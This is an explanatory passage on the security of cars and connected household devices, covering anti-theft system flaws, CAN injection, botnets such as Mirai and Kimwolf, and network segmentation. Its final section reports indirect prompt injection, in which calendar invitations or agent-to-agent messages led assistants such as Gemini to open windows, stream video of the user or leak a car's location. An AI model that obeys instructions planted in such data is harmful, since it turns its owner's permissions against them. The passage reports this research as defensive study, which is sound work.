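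Researchers at the University of California San Diego came across Bluetooth-controlled aftermarket car security systems by accident in 2018, when they were searching for card skimmers hidden in gas pumps and kept picking up a Bluetooth signal they didn't recognize (UC San Diego Today, *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*). Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) later compared six of these systems in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*. Three had robust security, but KARR, CarLink and Rockledge had critical flaws in how they paired with a phone or authenticated it.

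KARR devices were vulnerable because they all shared one key. The maker's app contained the key, so the researchers could extract it and write their own app. From up to five yards away, this app could lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn and flash the headlights of any car with the device. It could also prevent the car from starting, but not stop a running engine. KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system* (2026) reports that the locks and horn responded even while someone was driving. Jalopnik's *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking* adds that one button in the app set off the horns and lights of a group of cars at once.

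A phone that keeps a parked car from starting is a clear example of one device disabling another, and neither needs AI. The app could not start a car with KARR, so a thief who got inside would still need a locksmith's tool to make a new key.

The study identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles, and the researchers raised their estimate to at least 2.2 million after further analysis. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, KARR says that the risk is low, that only a small percentage of its devices are affected, and that it has seen no real break-in that used the flaw. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that every KARR device used the same key.

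The researchers reported the flaw on January 21, 2025, and the maker released a patch on July 20, 2026, which each owner has to install through the app. Aaron Schulman, who led the work, told KPBS that about half of the people with a KARR device don't know they have one, so many cars will probably stay vulnerable for years. His team recommends that such devices accept a new phone only after someone presses a button inside the car, which would have kept a stranger outside from connecting even with the right key.

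Thieves can also skip the radio and connect directly to the wiring, a method called CAN injection. *CAN Injection* (2023), by the automotive engineer Ken Tindell, explains how thieves used it to steal a Toyota RAV4 from Ian Tabor, a security researcher in London. They reached the CAN bus from outside the car, through the wiring at a headlight. A device disguised as a portable speaker imitated the computer that detects the wireless key and sent a message that a valid key was present. The gateway passed this message to the engine computer, which released the immobilizer, the function that prevents a vehicle from starting.

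The gateway was working properly. The engine computer needs the message that indicates whether the key is present, so the gateway has to let it through. But the car had no way to check whether the right computer had sent it.

### Barriers inside the car

In a well-designed car, the infotainment and driving systems have separate wiring, so an attacker who controls the infotainment system cannot directly send messages on the bus that serves the brakes. The Jeep lacked this separation because a single chip connected to both of its buses.

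The attacker's message therefore has to go through the gateway. The gateway checks each message's identifier and the bus it arrived on against a table of permitted routes. For example, speed readings may travel from the driving domain to the screen, but the table has no route for a brake command in the other direction, so the gateway drops it. Some rules also depend on what the car is doing. A workshop needs diagnostic commands to test the brakes, but the gateway can block them while the wheels are turning.

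Filtering can't stop an intruder from using a route that the car needs for ordinary purposes. If the driver can set the temperature on the touchscreen, the car needs a route from the touchscreen to the heater. This may be why the ID.4's comfort functions were easier to reach than its brakes.

Newer cars replace many small computers with a few powerful ones, so infotainment and some driving functions may share a chip, with no wire between them for a gateway to filter. Carmakers can separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Each virtual computer runs its own operating system in its own part of the memory, and the hardware blocks it from reading or writing anywhere else. The infotainment side has no direct access to the CAN bus and can only send requests through a restricted channel to another virtual computer, which checks each request before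 acting on it.

This arrangement saves money and weight, but the boundary now depends on software. A flaw in the hypervisor or in the channel could let an intruder cross it. BMW keeps a physical boundary between infotainment and automated driving by running them on separate computers.

Intrusion detection looks for malicious messages that have got past the other barriers. This is easier because CAN traffic is very regular. If the brake computer normally reports wheel speed every 10 milliseconds and the reports start arriving twice as often, a second sender is probably imitating it. A detector can also flag impossible values, such as a jump from 30 to 90 miles per hour in a tenth of a second.

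False alarms limit what a detector can safely do. On a bus that carries 2,000 messages a second, a detector that wrongly flags one message in a million raises a false alarm about every eight minutes. If it blocked every message it flagged, it would sometimes discard a genuine brake message. Detectors therefore usually record the event or report it to the maker, which is more useful for preventing later attacks than for stopping the current one.

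### Proving who sent a message

Message authentication addresses the weakness that both the Jeep attack and CAN injection relied on. The most common standard is SecOC (Secure Onboard Communication) from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops shared software standards.

Under SecOC, the sending and receiving computers hold the same secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code, called a tag, from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the result doesn't match the tag. Someone who connects a device behind a headlight doesn't have the key, so they can't produce the right tag.

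With SecOC, any computer that can check a tag can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. An attacker who takes over a receiver can therefore imitate the sender to every other computer that shares the key. The digital signatures that protect Tesla's remote commands avoid this weakness because the key that verifies a signature cannot create one. Carmakers accept the weakness in SecOC because shared-key tags are much shorter than signatures and much faster to compute. Length matters on an original CAN bus, where a message holds only eight bytes of data. One standard SecOC profile uses three bytes for the tag and one for the counter, which leaves four for the content.

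The counter, which the standard calls a freshness value, prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine "key present" message, tag included, and sends it again later. Each message has a higher number than the one before, so a receiver that has accepted message 4,017 rejects any later copy of it. The attacker can't change the number, because the tag depends on it. The message includes only the last byte of the counter, and the receiver fills in the rest from its own records. The San Diego researchers found that Rockledge's anti-theft system was vulnerable to replay. An attacker who recorded an owner's phone operating the system could play the recording back to gain access.

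### Guessing a tag

A three-byte tag has 2²⁴ possible values, so a random guess has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right. An attacker who can send 100 guesses a second needs about 47 hours on average, and has about a 2 percent chance of succeeding in the first hour. Crossing off failed guesses doesn't help, because the correct tag changes each time the genuine sender's counter advances.

A thief is unlikely to spend two days beside a parked car, but could leave a hidden device there to keep trying. A limit on failed tries makes this impractical too.

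| Rule at the receiver | Average time until it accepts a forgery |
|---|---|
| No limit, 100 tries a second | 47 hours |
| A one-minute pause after every ten failures | 3.2 years |
| Ten failures per trip, at 1,000 trips a year | About 1,700 years |

However, if the receiver ignores all messages of that type during the pause, the attacker can use the limit to block the genuine sender by sending ten bad tags. This is a nuisance for a door lock, but for the brakes it could be worse than the forgery the limit was meant to prevent. A brake computer should therefore discard the bad messages and continue to accept good ones.

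The limit matters less for brakes than for doors, because a single forged message may open a door but has little effect on brakes. If the genuine sender transmits every 10 milliseconds, its next message replaces the forged one almost immediately, so an attacker would need about 100 correct guesses in a row to hold the brakes on for one second.

A tag proves only that a computer with the key produced the message. It does not protect against an accessory like KARR, which can stop a car from starting through its connection to the immobilizer wiring. It also does not help if an attacker has taken over the legitimate sender, which will put valid tags on false messages. Storing the key in a separate security chip prevents the attacker from copying it but not from using it while they control the computer.

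This matters most in cars that drive themselves. The computer that runs the driving models is a legitimate sender of steering and braking commands, so whoever controls it can send them without having to guess. The remaining protection is for the component receiving a command to check whether it makes sense, like the check that accepted Miller and Valasek's steering commands only in reverse. Such a check is easy to write for a parking assistant, which never needs to turn the wheel at highway speed, but much harder for an automated driving system, which sometimes has to brake hard or swerve.

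## How a compromised household device attacks others

Taking over a car's controls usually requires a skilled team, but an attacker can take over some cheap TV boxes with a single message. The attacker may then use the compromised box to attack other devices in the home or anywhere on the internet. Security researchers call using one compromised device to reach another "lateral movement."

An attack within a home often begins with finding the other devices on the network. When a phone looks for a printer, it sends a request to every device on the network, and the printer replies with its name, model and address. A compromised camera can send the same request. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examined the local traffic of 93 household devices in a laboratory and data that volunteers had collected at home. Devices revealed names, unique identifiers and other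 sensitive details to anything on the network. An attacker can use such replies to pick out models with a known flaw.

Discovery matters more because not every device checks who is contacting it. A home router normally drops incoming connections that no device inside has requested, so many makers treat anything on the home network as if it belonged to the owner. *All Things Considered* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analyzed security scans of 83 million devices in 16 million households. Nearly half of the TP-Link home routers in Eastern Europe and Central Asia had guessable passwords, compared with less than 17 percent in North America. A compromised device that guesses the router's password may be able to change the network settings for the whole home.

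After taking over a device, an attacker usually installs a program that contacts a server and waits for commands. A group of devices controlled by one operator in this way is called a botnet. Their attacks are coordinated only in that every device carries out the same command.

### Mirai and its successors

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and spread mainly among cameras, routers and video recorders directly exposed to the internet. Each infected device tried random internet addresses until it found a login service, then tried factory usernames and passwords from a short list. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts its peak at about 600,000 devices.

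In October 2016, devices infected with Mirai malware sent Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, more traffic than it could handle. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became unreachable for many users. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many devices overload one target.

A flood of network traffic can also disable a household system. Metropolitan.fi reported that in late 2016 an attack made the heating controllers of two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, restart repeatedly, which stopped the heating. It isn't clear what kind of devices sent the traffic.

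BrickerBot, which the security firm Radware described in April 2017, did more lasting damage. Like Mirai, it logged in to devices with factory passwords, but it then corrupted their storage so that they stopped working. Radware traced many of the attacks to other people's network equipment, so compromised devices were apparently destroying other devices.

The creators of the Mirai malware leaked its code in September 2016, and other criminals still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a version active since July 2026 that can relay an attacker's traffic into the network behind an infected router. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mirai made up 92.9 percent of the distinct malware files that the security company Zscaler blocked on connected devices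 in the year to August 2026. That figure counts versions of the malware rather than infected devices and covers only Zscaler's customers.

The Kairos botnet, which attacked Russian companies in November 2026, still uses an old way in, administrator accounts with no password, according to CNews' *Эксперты StormWall обнаружили в России первые DDoS-атаки с участием ботнета Kairos* (2026). The article relays findings from StormWall, which sells protection against such attacks.

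### How Kimwolf got past the router

A router that blocked incoming connections would have protected most of Mirai's victims, but it did not protect against Kimwolf. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported in January that Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, based on a count by Synthient, a startup that tracks residential proxy services. About two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication.

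Residential proxy services sell access to other people's home internet connections, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. They depend on software inside the home, which often arrives hidden in a phone game or preinstalled on a TV box. The software connects to the proxy company, and the router lets customers' requests in through that connection because a device inside the home opened it.

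Proxy companies tried to keep customers out of the home network by refusing requests for local addresses. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, discovered that Kimwolf's operators got around this block by using domain names that pointed to local addresses. The companies' filters did not check where the names pointed.

Once inside the local network, the operators looked for devices with Android Debug Bridge switched on. This diagnostic feature is meant for configuring and testing devices at the factory. Nearly all the TV boxes Brundage bought and tested arrived with it enabled, and it gave anyone on the local network full control without authentication. A visitor whose phone contained proxy software could therefore expose a household's TV box just by joining the Wi-Fi.

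Many boxes had both proxy software and the open diagnostic feature. An attacker could take over such a box through its own proxy connection, without crossing the home network. Separating the box from the other devices on the home network would have protected those devices but would not have prevented the takeover.

Kimwolf's operators made money by installing apps on the infected devices, hiring them out for DDoS attacks and selling access to the devices' internet connections. Unlimited use of these connections cost about $1,400 a month, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Krebs on Security reported on January 20 that Kimwolf was also found in company and government networks, which a forgotten TV box might share with far more valuable machines.

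### What the takedowns achieved

A botnet's devices have to find their operator's servers, so defenders often try to seize the servers or their domain names. Unknown parties took down Kimwolf's domain names at least three times in December 2025, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. After one such takedown, Brundage watched the botnet grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. The takedown had cut the operators' contact with the boxes but had not made the boxes any harder to infect again.

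The operators also made the next takedown harder. *Kimwolf v7*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines a version of the malware found in February 2026. This version looks up its servers through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, which has no central registrar that could remove an entry, and has a backup address on the Tor anonymity network.

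Closing the route into homes probably did more lasting good. IPIDEA, the proxy company whose network Kimwolf was using most, blocked access to local devices on December 27, 2025, and dozens of other proxy companies made similar fixes after Synthient's warnings.

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices. Police in Ontario arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on May 20. According to Krebs on Security, US prosecutors accuse him of operating Kimwolf, and he could receive up to ten years in prison if a US court convicts him. He also faces charges in Canada. CyberMaterial, a security news site, wrote after the arrest that court records showed Kimwolf was operating again despite the March seizure.

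The botnet's present size is uncertain. In November, Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) described it as broken into "much smaller pieces" but gave no number. Earlier counts also differ. The Chinese security firm XLab found 1.8 million devices in December 2025, and the US court documents refer to about one million, according to InCyber. Counting is difficult partly because home internet addresses change. Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from a botnet of some two million devices, so counting addresses would have overstated its size about sixfold.

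The number of very large DDoS attacks is only a rough guide to the effect of the March takedown. Cloudflare (2026), which shields websites from such attacks, counted 251 above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that the takedown may be the reason. But such attacks had increased more than sixfold between the first quarter and the second, just after the takedown, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026. Attackers were also shifting towards methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the totals don't reflect botnets alone.

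### Boxes that arrive infected

Some products are already under an attacker's control when the buyer opens the package. On November 2, 2026, Google announced that it had shut down the servers behind XCPE, a hidden program on more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google blames Videostrong Technology, a Chinese company that made many of the boxes, and says Videostrong sold criminals access.

Those criminals could take screenshots, enter keystrokes and collect account details, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026). The box could therefore send out information about its owner as well as relay strangers' traffic. If the owner deletes the app, it reinstalls itself from a protected part of the storage when the box restarts.

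Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests. Videostrong got around them by loading the malicious software only when a customer first started the box, so certification didn't show how the box would behave in use. Google says it has since closed this gap.

Krebs on Security reported in June 2026 that another botnet, Popa, had made millions of TV boxes relay traffic for four years before researchers linked it to NetNut, a proxy provider owned by a publicly traded Israeli company. In one week that June, Google counted at least 316 groups of attackers using the network, according to TechSpot. The FBI and its industry partners seized hundreds of NetNut's domains in July.

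### Lamps, robots and cars that could infect each other

Mirai and Kimwolf spread over the internet, so cutting off their servers can at least interrupt them. Malware that passes directly from one device to the next by radio would not need a server or an internet connection. Researchers have demonstrated the techniques needed for such a worm (malware that spreads by itself) on lamps and robots.

In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues studied Philips Hue lamps, which communicate over Zigbee, a short-range radio standard. A lamp was supposed to accept a new controller only from a few centimeters away, but a software flaw let the researchers skip this check. They took over lamps in an office building from a drone about 350 meters away. They also measured a lamp's power consumption to recover the secret key that lamps of the same type used to check new software. Anyone with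 the key could write malicious software that all these lamps would accept as genuine, including software that spread from lamp to lamp.

The researchers then estimated how many lamps a city would need for an infection to sustain itself. Suppose an infected lamp can reach any other within 100 meters. If lamps are sparse, the infection fills a small cluster and stops at its edge, but if they are dense enough, the clusters join up and one infected lamp can start an outbreak across the city. According to percolation theory, the mathematics of such networks, the transition occurs when each lamp has an average of about 4.5 others within range. The number is well above one because lamps close together mostly reach the same neighbors.

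With *A* for the area of the city and *R* for the radio range, the number of lamps needed is:

N ≈ 4.5 × A / (πR²)

Paris covers about 105 square kilometers, and a circle with a radius of 100 meters covers about 0.0314 square kilometers. This gives roughly 15,000 lamps. Halving the range to 50 meters raises the number to about 60,000. In the calculation, lamps are also placed at random, whereas real ones cluster in homes and offices, with walls, parks and rivers between them. Philips fixed the takeover flaw in October 2016, and the researchers never released a worm.

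In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a weakness in four models of walking robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth from anyone who had a key, which was the same in every robot, and did not check the settings for hidden commands. The researchers concluded that an infected robot could find others nearby and take them over without human help. The example they published showed that an attacker could get in and restart a robot, but it did not show an infection spreading between robots. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

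The 2015 Jeep attack could also have spread from car to car as a worm. Miller and Valasek pointed out that an infected vehicle could search the Sprint network for other vulnerable vehicles and infect them without any action by their drivers. They estimated from their scans that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. The worm would have let one car disable many others, but the researchers did not build it, and Sprint blocked the connections it would have used.

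### Putting devices on separate networks

Households can limit an attacker's movement from one device to another by dividing the home network into segments. Devices within a segment can exchange messages, but the router blocks traffic between segments unless a rule allows it. The simplest version is a guest network, which gives visitors internet access without letting them reach the main network. An owner can also put a cheap TV box on the guest network.

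Client isolation goes further by blocking direct traffic between devices on the same Wi-Fi network. With it, a compromised TV box in a hotel room should be unable to contact the guest's laptop over the hotel's Wi-Fi. Operators often leave it off. *Off-Path TCP Hijacking in Wi-Fi Networks* (2024) tested 80 networks in places such as bookstores and found it enabled on only 11, though home networks may differ.

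Even when client isolation is on, an attacker may be able to bypass it. Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *AirSnitch* that the Wi-Fi standard doesn't define client isolation, so each maker has designed its own version. CyberInsider reports that they tested five recent home routers, two open-source router systems and several business products, and that at least one attack worked on each.

A router shares a key with all its Wi-Fi devices so that they can read messages meant for everyone. A malicious device can use this key to send another device a message that appears to come from the router. Some routers block messages sent directly between devices but forward the same messages if the sender addresses them to the router first.

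An intruder who controls a device on the Wi-Fi, such as a compromised household device, can use the attacks to intercept a neighbor's traffic. Properly encrypted messages remain unreadable, so the danger is greatest for devices that rely on the network to protect them. Client isolation is still worth enabling because Zhou and colleagues confirm that it stops an older, widely known interception method.

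### Twenty devices on one network or three

A hypothetical home shows how much separating devices can limit the damage from an attack. Three of its 20 devices (two TV boxes and a digital photo frame) share the open diagnostic feature that Kimwolf used. An attacker enters through one of the TV boxes.

If all 20 devices share one network, the attacker can reach the other 19 from the first compromised device. The second TV box and the photo frame have the same flaw, so the attacker soon controls three devices and can use them to probe the remaining 17 for other weaknesses.

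The owner then creates three segments:

- **Personal (7 devices):** two phones, two laptops, a tablet, a printer and a storage drive.
- **Home (8 devices):** the hub, heater, door lock, robot vacuum, two lamps, a camera and the car.
- **Entertainment (5 devices):** a television, the two TV boxes, the photo frame and a smart speaker.

The number of device pairs that can exchange messages falls from 190 to 59. The effect on the attack depends on where the flawed devices are.

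| Arrangement | Devices the attacker controls | Other devices within reach |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 3 | 17 |
| Three segments, all flawed devices in Entertainment | 3 | 2 |
| Three segments of the same sizes, one flawed device in each | 1 | 4 |
| Flawed devices in Entertainment, with working client isolation there | 1 | 0 |

Putting the flawed devices in one network segment keeps an attacker who compromises one of them away from the laptops, the door lock and the car, but the attacker can still reach the other flawed devices. Spreading them across segments limits the attacker to one of them, but leaves a weak device in every segment. A single phone with proxy software in the Personal segment would then expose the laptops and the storage drive. Since owners rarely know which devices share a flaw, it is usually better to keep cheap devices that get no updates together, away from anything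 important.

The separation also stops some features from working. A phone in the Personal segment can no longer find the television to play a video on it, and the camera in the Home segment can't save recordings to the storage drive. The smart speaker can't contact the lamps directly. Commands that go through a maker's servers still work, because each device needs only its own internet connection.

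This also means that segmenting the network can't protect a device from a flaw in those servers. An attacker with the kind of access that exposed thousands of DJI vacuums could reach a vacuum whichever segment it was on.

The owner can restore some functions with narrow rules. For example, the router could let phones open connections to the television, and let the television reply but not open connections to the phones. Many devices find each other through messages that don't cross segments, so the router may also have to relay those. Each exception is a path an attacker could use. If the television can open connections to the storage drive, a compromised television can try to read or delete the family's files.

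None of the arrangements prevents the infected TV box from flooding a stranger's website, because they all leave its internet connection open.

### Limiting each device to what it needs

The standard RFC 8520, *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), could restrict that connection as well. The maker writes a profile that lists the connections a device needs. When the device joins the network, it gives the router a web address for the profile, and the router blocks all other connections. A photo frame might be allowed to contact only the maker's photo and update servers, so it couldn't flood a website or probe the laptop.

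This suits devices with a narrow purpose. A laptop needs to reach almost any website, so it would be hard to write a useful list for one. The router also has to identify each device correctly. According to the specification, a compromised device might point to another device's profile to gain more access, unless a certificate ties it to the right one. The arrangement also depends on an honest maker, since Videostrong could have listed its criminal customers' servers as connections that its TV boxes needed.

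In a home that uses Matter, each device has an access list that limits what a compromised device elsewhere in the home can make it do. This protection doesn't depend on the router, and it works even when all the devices share one network.

Matter's factory certificate is less useful against lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised device to reach others. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a lamp's software can leave the certificate in place, so the lamp stays on the home network and keeps any permissions it already has.

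An access list also can't protect a device that fails before checking it. The public catalogue entry CVE-2024-3297 describes such a flaw in Matter versions before 1.1. An attacker could resend altered versions of the message that opens a secure connection and make the receiving device stop responding until someone turned it off and on again.

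## AI assistants that act on other devices

An attacker who has compromised a TV box still has to get past a heater's access list to control the heater. An AI assistant is often already on that list because the owner wants it to operate the heater. One device can therefore control another through the assistant, even if neither has a flaw. For example, a driver can turn off the heater at home by asking the car's AI assistant.

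### What car and home assistants can operate

Carmakers linked cars and homes before assistants used today's language models. In January 2017, Ford announced that owners could lock, unlock and start their cars by speaking to an Amazon Echo at home. It also planned to let drivers use Alexa, Amazon's assistant, to switch on lights or open a garage door from the car. Amazon's servers normally pass such requests to the device maker's servers, which then send the command to the device.

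Newer assistants understand ordinary speech much better. Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* that BMW's assistant uses a language model from Amazon, Volkswagen's uses ChatGPT and Mercedes-Benz's uses Google's Gemini. Such assistants can already operate the car's climate control, windows and lighting.

Google began rolling out Gemini to cars with its built-in software in April 2026. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) explains that if a driver complains about fog and cold, Gemini will turn up the heat and switch on the defroster. Agnihotri, a product manager at Google, also promised that drivers would be able to access their information in Gmail, Calendar and Google Home "in the near future".

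That wording covers information but does not mention commands. On phones, however, Gemini can already operate lights, thermostats and locks through Google Home. If the car gets the same functions, a driver will be able to turn off a heater from the road. Strangers can send text to Gmail and Calendar, so the update would also give one assistant access to both their text and the heater.

According to press reports, General Motors does not give Gemini direct access to vehicle systems. GM (2026) announced Gemini for about four million US vehicles and said that it works through the infotainment system, but did not mention such a restriction. *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in*, in GM's service publication TechLink, lists climate control among the settings that owners can change through Gemini. Anna Santos, who manages GM's voice and AI products, told CNBC that an AI can do only so much if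 it only sits on top of the vehicle, according to 4troxoi's *Η General Motors θα λανσάρει νέο σύστημα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. These accounts are consistent if Gemini can request a few comfort functions but cannot send messages on the CAN bus itself.

GM is preparing its own assistant with closer links to the car. It can adjust the climate control, turn on the dome lights, and open the glove box and the charge port, according to Perez's *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*. The Cadillac Lyriq will get it first, through an over-the-air update, followed by the GMC Sierra and Chevrolet Silverado, according to Dnistran's *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*. Each function added for the driver is also one that an outsider could try to make the assistant perform.

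### How an outsider's text becomes a command

These assistants run on a large language model, a kind of AI that takes in text and produces text. To act on anything, the model needs tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model outputs a request in the right format. One tool might fetch today's appointments, and another might open a window.

Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on the calendar. The software fetches the appointments and adds them to the model's input with the user's question. If a stranger has written an instruction into the title of an appointment, the model receives that too, and nothing in the text reliably separates the user's wishes from the stranger's. The model may then output a request to open the window, which the software carries out.

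Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the stranger never talks to the assistant. The user's question leads the assistant to read the stranger's text.

Better authentication would not stop the attack, because the command comes from the user's assistant, which has permission to open the window. Authentication and permission checks do not establish whether the user wanted it open. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its real authority for the wrong person.

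*Every Component Passed Its Review*, a 2026 TROOPERS conference presentation, describes the same failure in Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak other emails to an outsider. The email system authenticated its input, access controls protected the model, and the tools checked permissions, so a review of each component on its own would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

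### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used prompt injection to operate real household devices. They attacked three versions of Google's assistant then in public use: Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones, and Google Assistant. The attacker put instructions into an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, then waited for the user to ask about emails, appointments or files. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts.

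The paper covers 14 scenarios in five classes.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text affects one conversation | Offensive messages, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text enters the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The calendar function that brought in the text also carries out the attack | Deleting or adding appointments |
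| Automatic agent invocation | Text from the calendar sets off a different function | Opening windows, switching on a boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens other apps on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, stealing appointments, stealing emails, spreading a worm |

The evidence for the 14 scenarios is uneven. The disinformation scenario relies on someone else's earlier demonstration, and the paper says attackers could build the worm from the email theft. The household device scenarios are among the better supported, with video of the windows opening.

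Gemini already had a safeguard against this kind of attack. It divided its work among specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home, and a central model selected which agent to use. The calendar agent could not start the home agent, but the central model could, and it received the calendar agent's results, including the title of the malicious invitation. The planted instruction also delayed the action until the user's next ordinary reply, so the window opened after the user thanked the assistant for reading out the appointments.

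The phone attacks went further by using the assistant to reach other apps. On Android, Gemini could open a browser or a video-call app, each of which had permissions that Gemini lacked. One invitation made the phone join the attacker's video meeting and stream video of the user. The assistant had made a device report on its owner through an app the owner had installed for another purpose.

An attacker needed little more than the target's email address. Some calendars add invitations only from known senders, which would block an invitation from a stranger but not one from a former partner or a colleague.

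### Working out one risk score

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk scale from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard carmakers use to assess cyberattacks. They rate each threat's impact and likelihood, then use a table to combine the two ratings.

For the impact of opening a window, the researchers rated four kinds of harm. The financial harm was negligible and the operational harm minor, since the user could simply close the window again. They rated the safety harm severe because a burglar might climb in, and the privacy harm critical because someone might photograph the occupant. The highest rating counts, so the overall impact is critical. (On the safety scale, their example of critical harm is an attacker hijacking the user's car during a drive. None of the 14 scenarios involves a car.)

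Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. The researchers scored the attack as they had carried it out, then again assuming a set of defences was in place.

| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialized machines) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
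| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (an email address) | 0 (how the safeguards work) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (an everyday question) | 2 (an everyday question) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely and, combined with a critical impact, gives a critical risk. With the defences, the average is 1.17, which counts as unlikely (0.6 to just under 1.2), and the risk drops to medium.

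The second result is sensitive to how long an attacker needs to prepare. If preparation took a few weeks instead of several months, the average would rise to 1.33, which counts as moderately likely, and the risk would be high. AI models that help write such attacks could plausibly save that much time.

The researchers report that 73 percent of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their list rates four threats critical, two very high and four high, which is 10 of 14, or 71 percent. They may have counted the video-streaming attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email. That would give 11 of 15, or 73 percent. With the defences, six of the threats drop to medium, four to low and four to very low. The rating for switching on the boiler, for example, drops from high to low.

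Those lower ratings assume the defences that the researchers proposed and do not come from a test of Google's fixes. The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers meant to recognize prompt injection. Google says it tested these measures internally and deployed them to all users before the paper came out. Its statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

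### When assistants talk to each other

A car's assistant could also receive instructions from another assistant. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets AI assistants exchange messages, so a car's assistant could book a table with a restaurant's assistant or ask a traffic service about delays. Stappen and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich analyzed what could go wrong.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol protects the connection and authenticates the sender, but it leaves each receiving assistant to check what a message contains. An attacker who takes over a restaurant's assistant can therefore send a car's assistant a properly authenticated message that contains a malicious instruction. The protocol also has no way to mark whether an instruction came from a person or another assistant, so both can reach the car's model with the same authority. Fields with a fixed purpose,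 such as a file description, can also hold free text, and developers may neglect to check them because they look like ordinary data.

The researchers divide an attack into a poison path, which delivers the malicious text to the assistant, and a trigger path, which makes the assistant read it. In the Gemini attack, the invitation was the poison and the user's question about appointments was the trigger. The difficulty of a step is the difficulty of delivering the text plus that of any trigger it needs. An assistant that reads new messages by itself removes most of the difficulty of the trigger, which is a reason for caution about assistants that monitor a driver's inbox.

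Two of the examples amount to making a car report its location or disabling it. In the first, an attacker plants a rule in the assistant's long-term memory that sends the car's location to an outsider whenever the temperature exceeds 25°C. The rule could stay there long after the conversation in which it was planted. In the second, a planted rule runs the heating or air conditioning at full power to drain an electric car's battery.

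Draining a car's battery by running its heater would probably be slow. A heater drawing 5 kilowatts continuously would take 15 hours to empty a full 75-kilowatt-hour battery, and the owner or a time limit might well stop it first. If the car arrived home with 5 percent charge, the heater would empty the battery in less than an hour. An assistant with permission to control the climate therefore has some power to strand the car, although climate control would not usually be listed as a safety function.

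These attacks are theoretical. The researchers' open-source tool finds routes through a diagram of a system, but it treats every route as equally easy to exploit, and they have not tested the results on production cars. *A2ABreak* (2026), a later analysis of the protocol's specification, notes that security researchers have given A2A limited attention. Earlier work concentrated on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

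Vehicles' radio (V2X) messages could also carry planted instructions if a language model reads them. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) lists this as one of five families of attack on AI systems that use V2X. Another family splits the instruction across two messages, and a third disguises it by using a different language or look-alike characters. A filter that searches for suspicious English phrases would miss many of these attacks, and a valid digital signature would not make the text safe to obey.

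### Reaching the driving system

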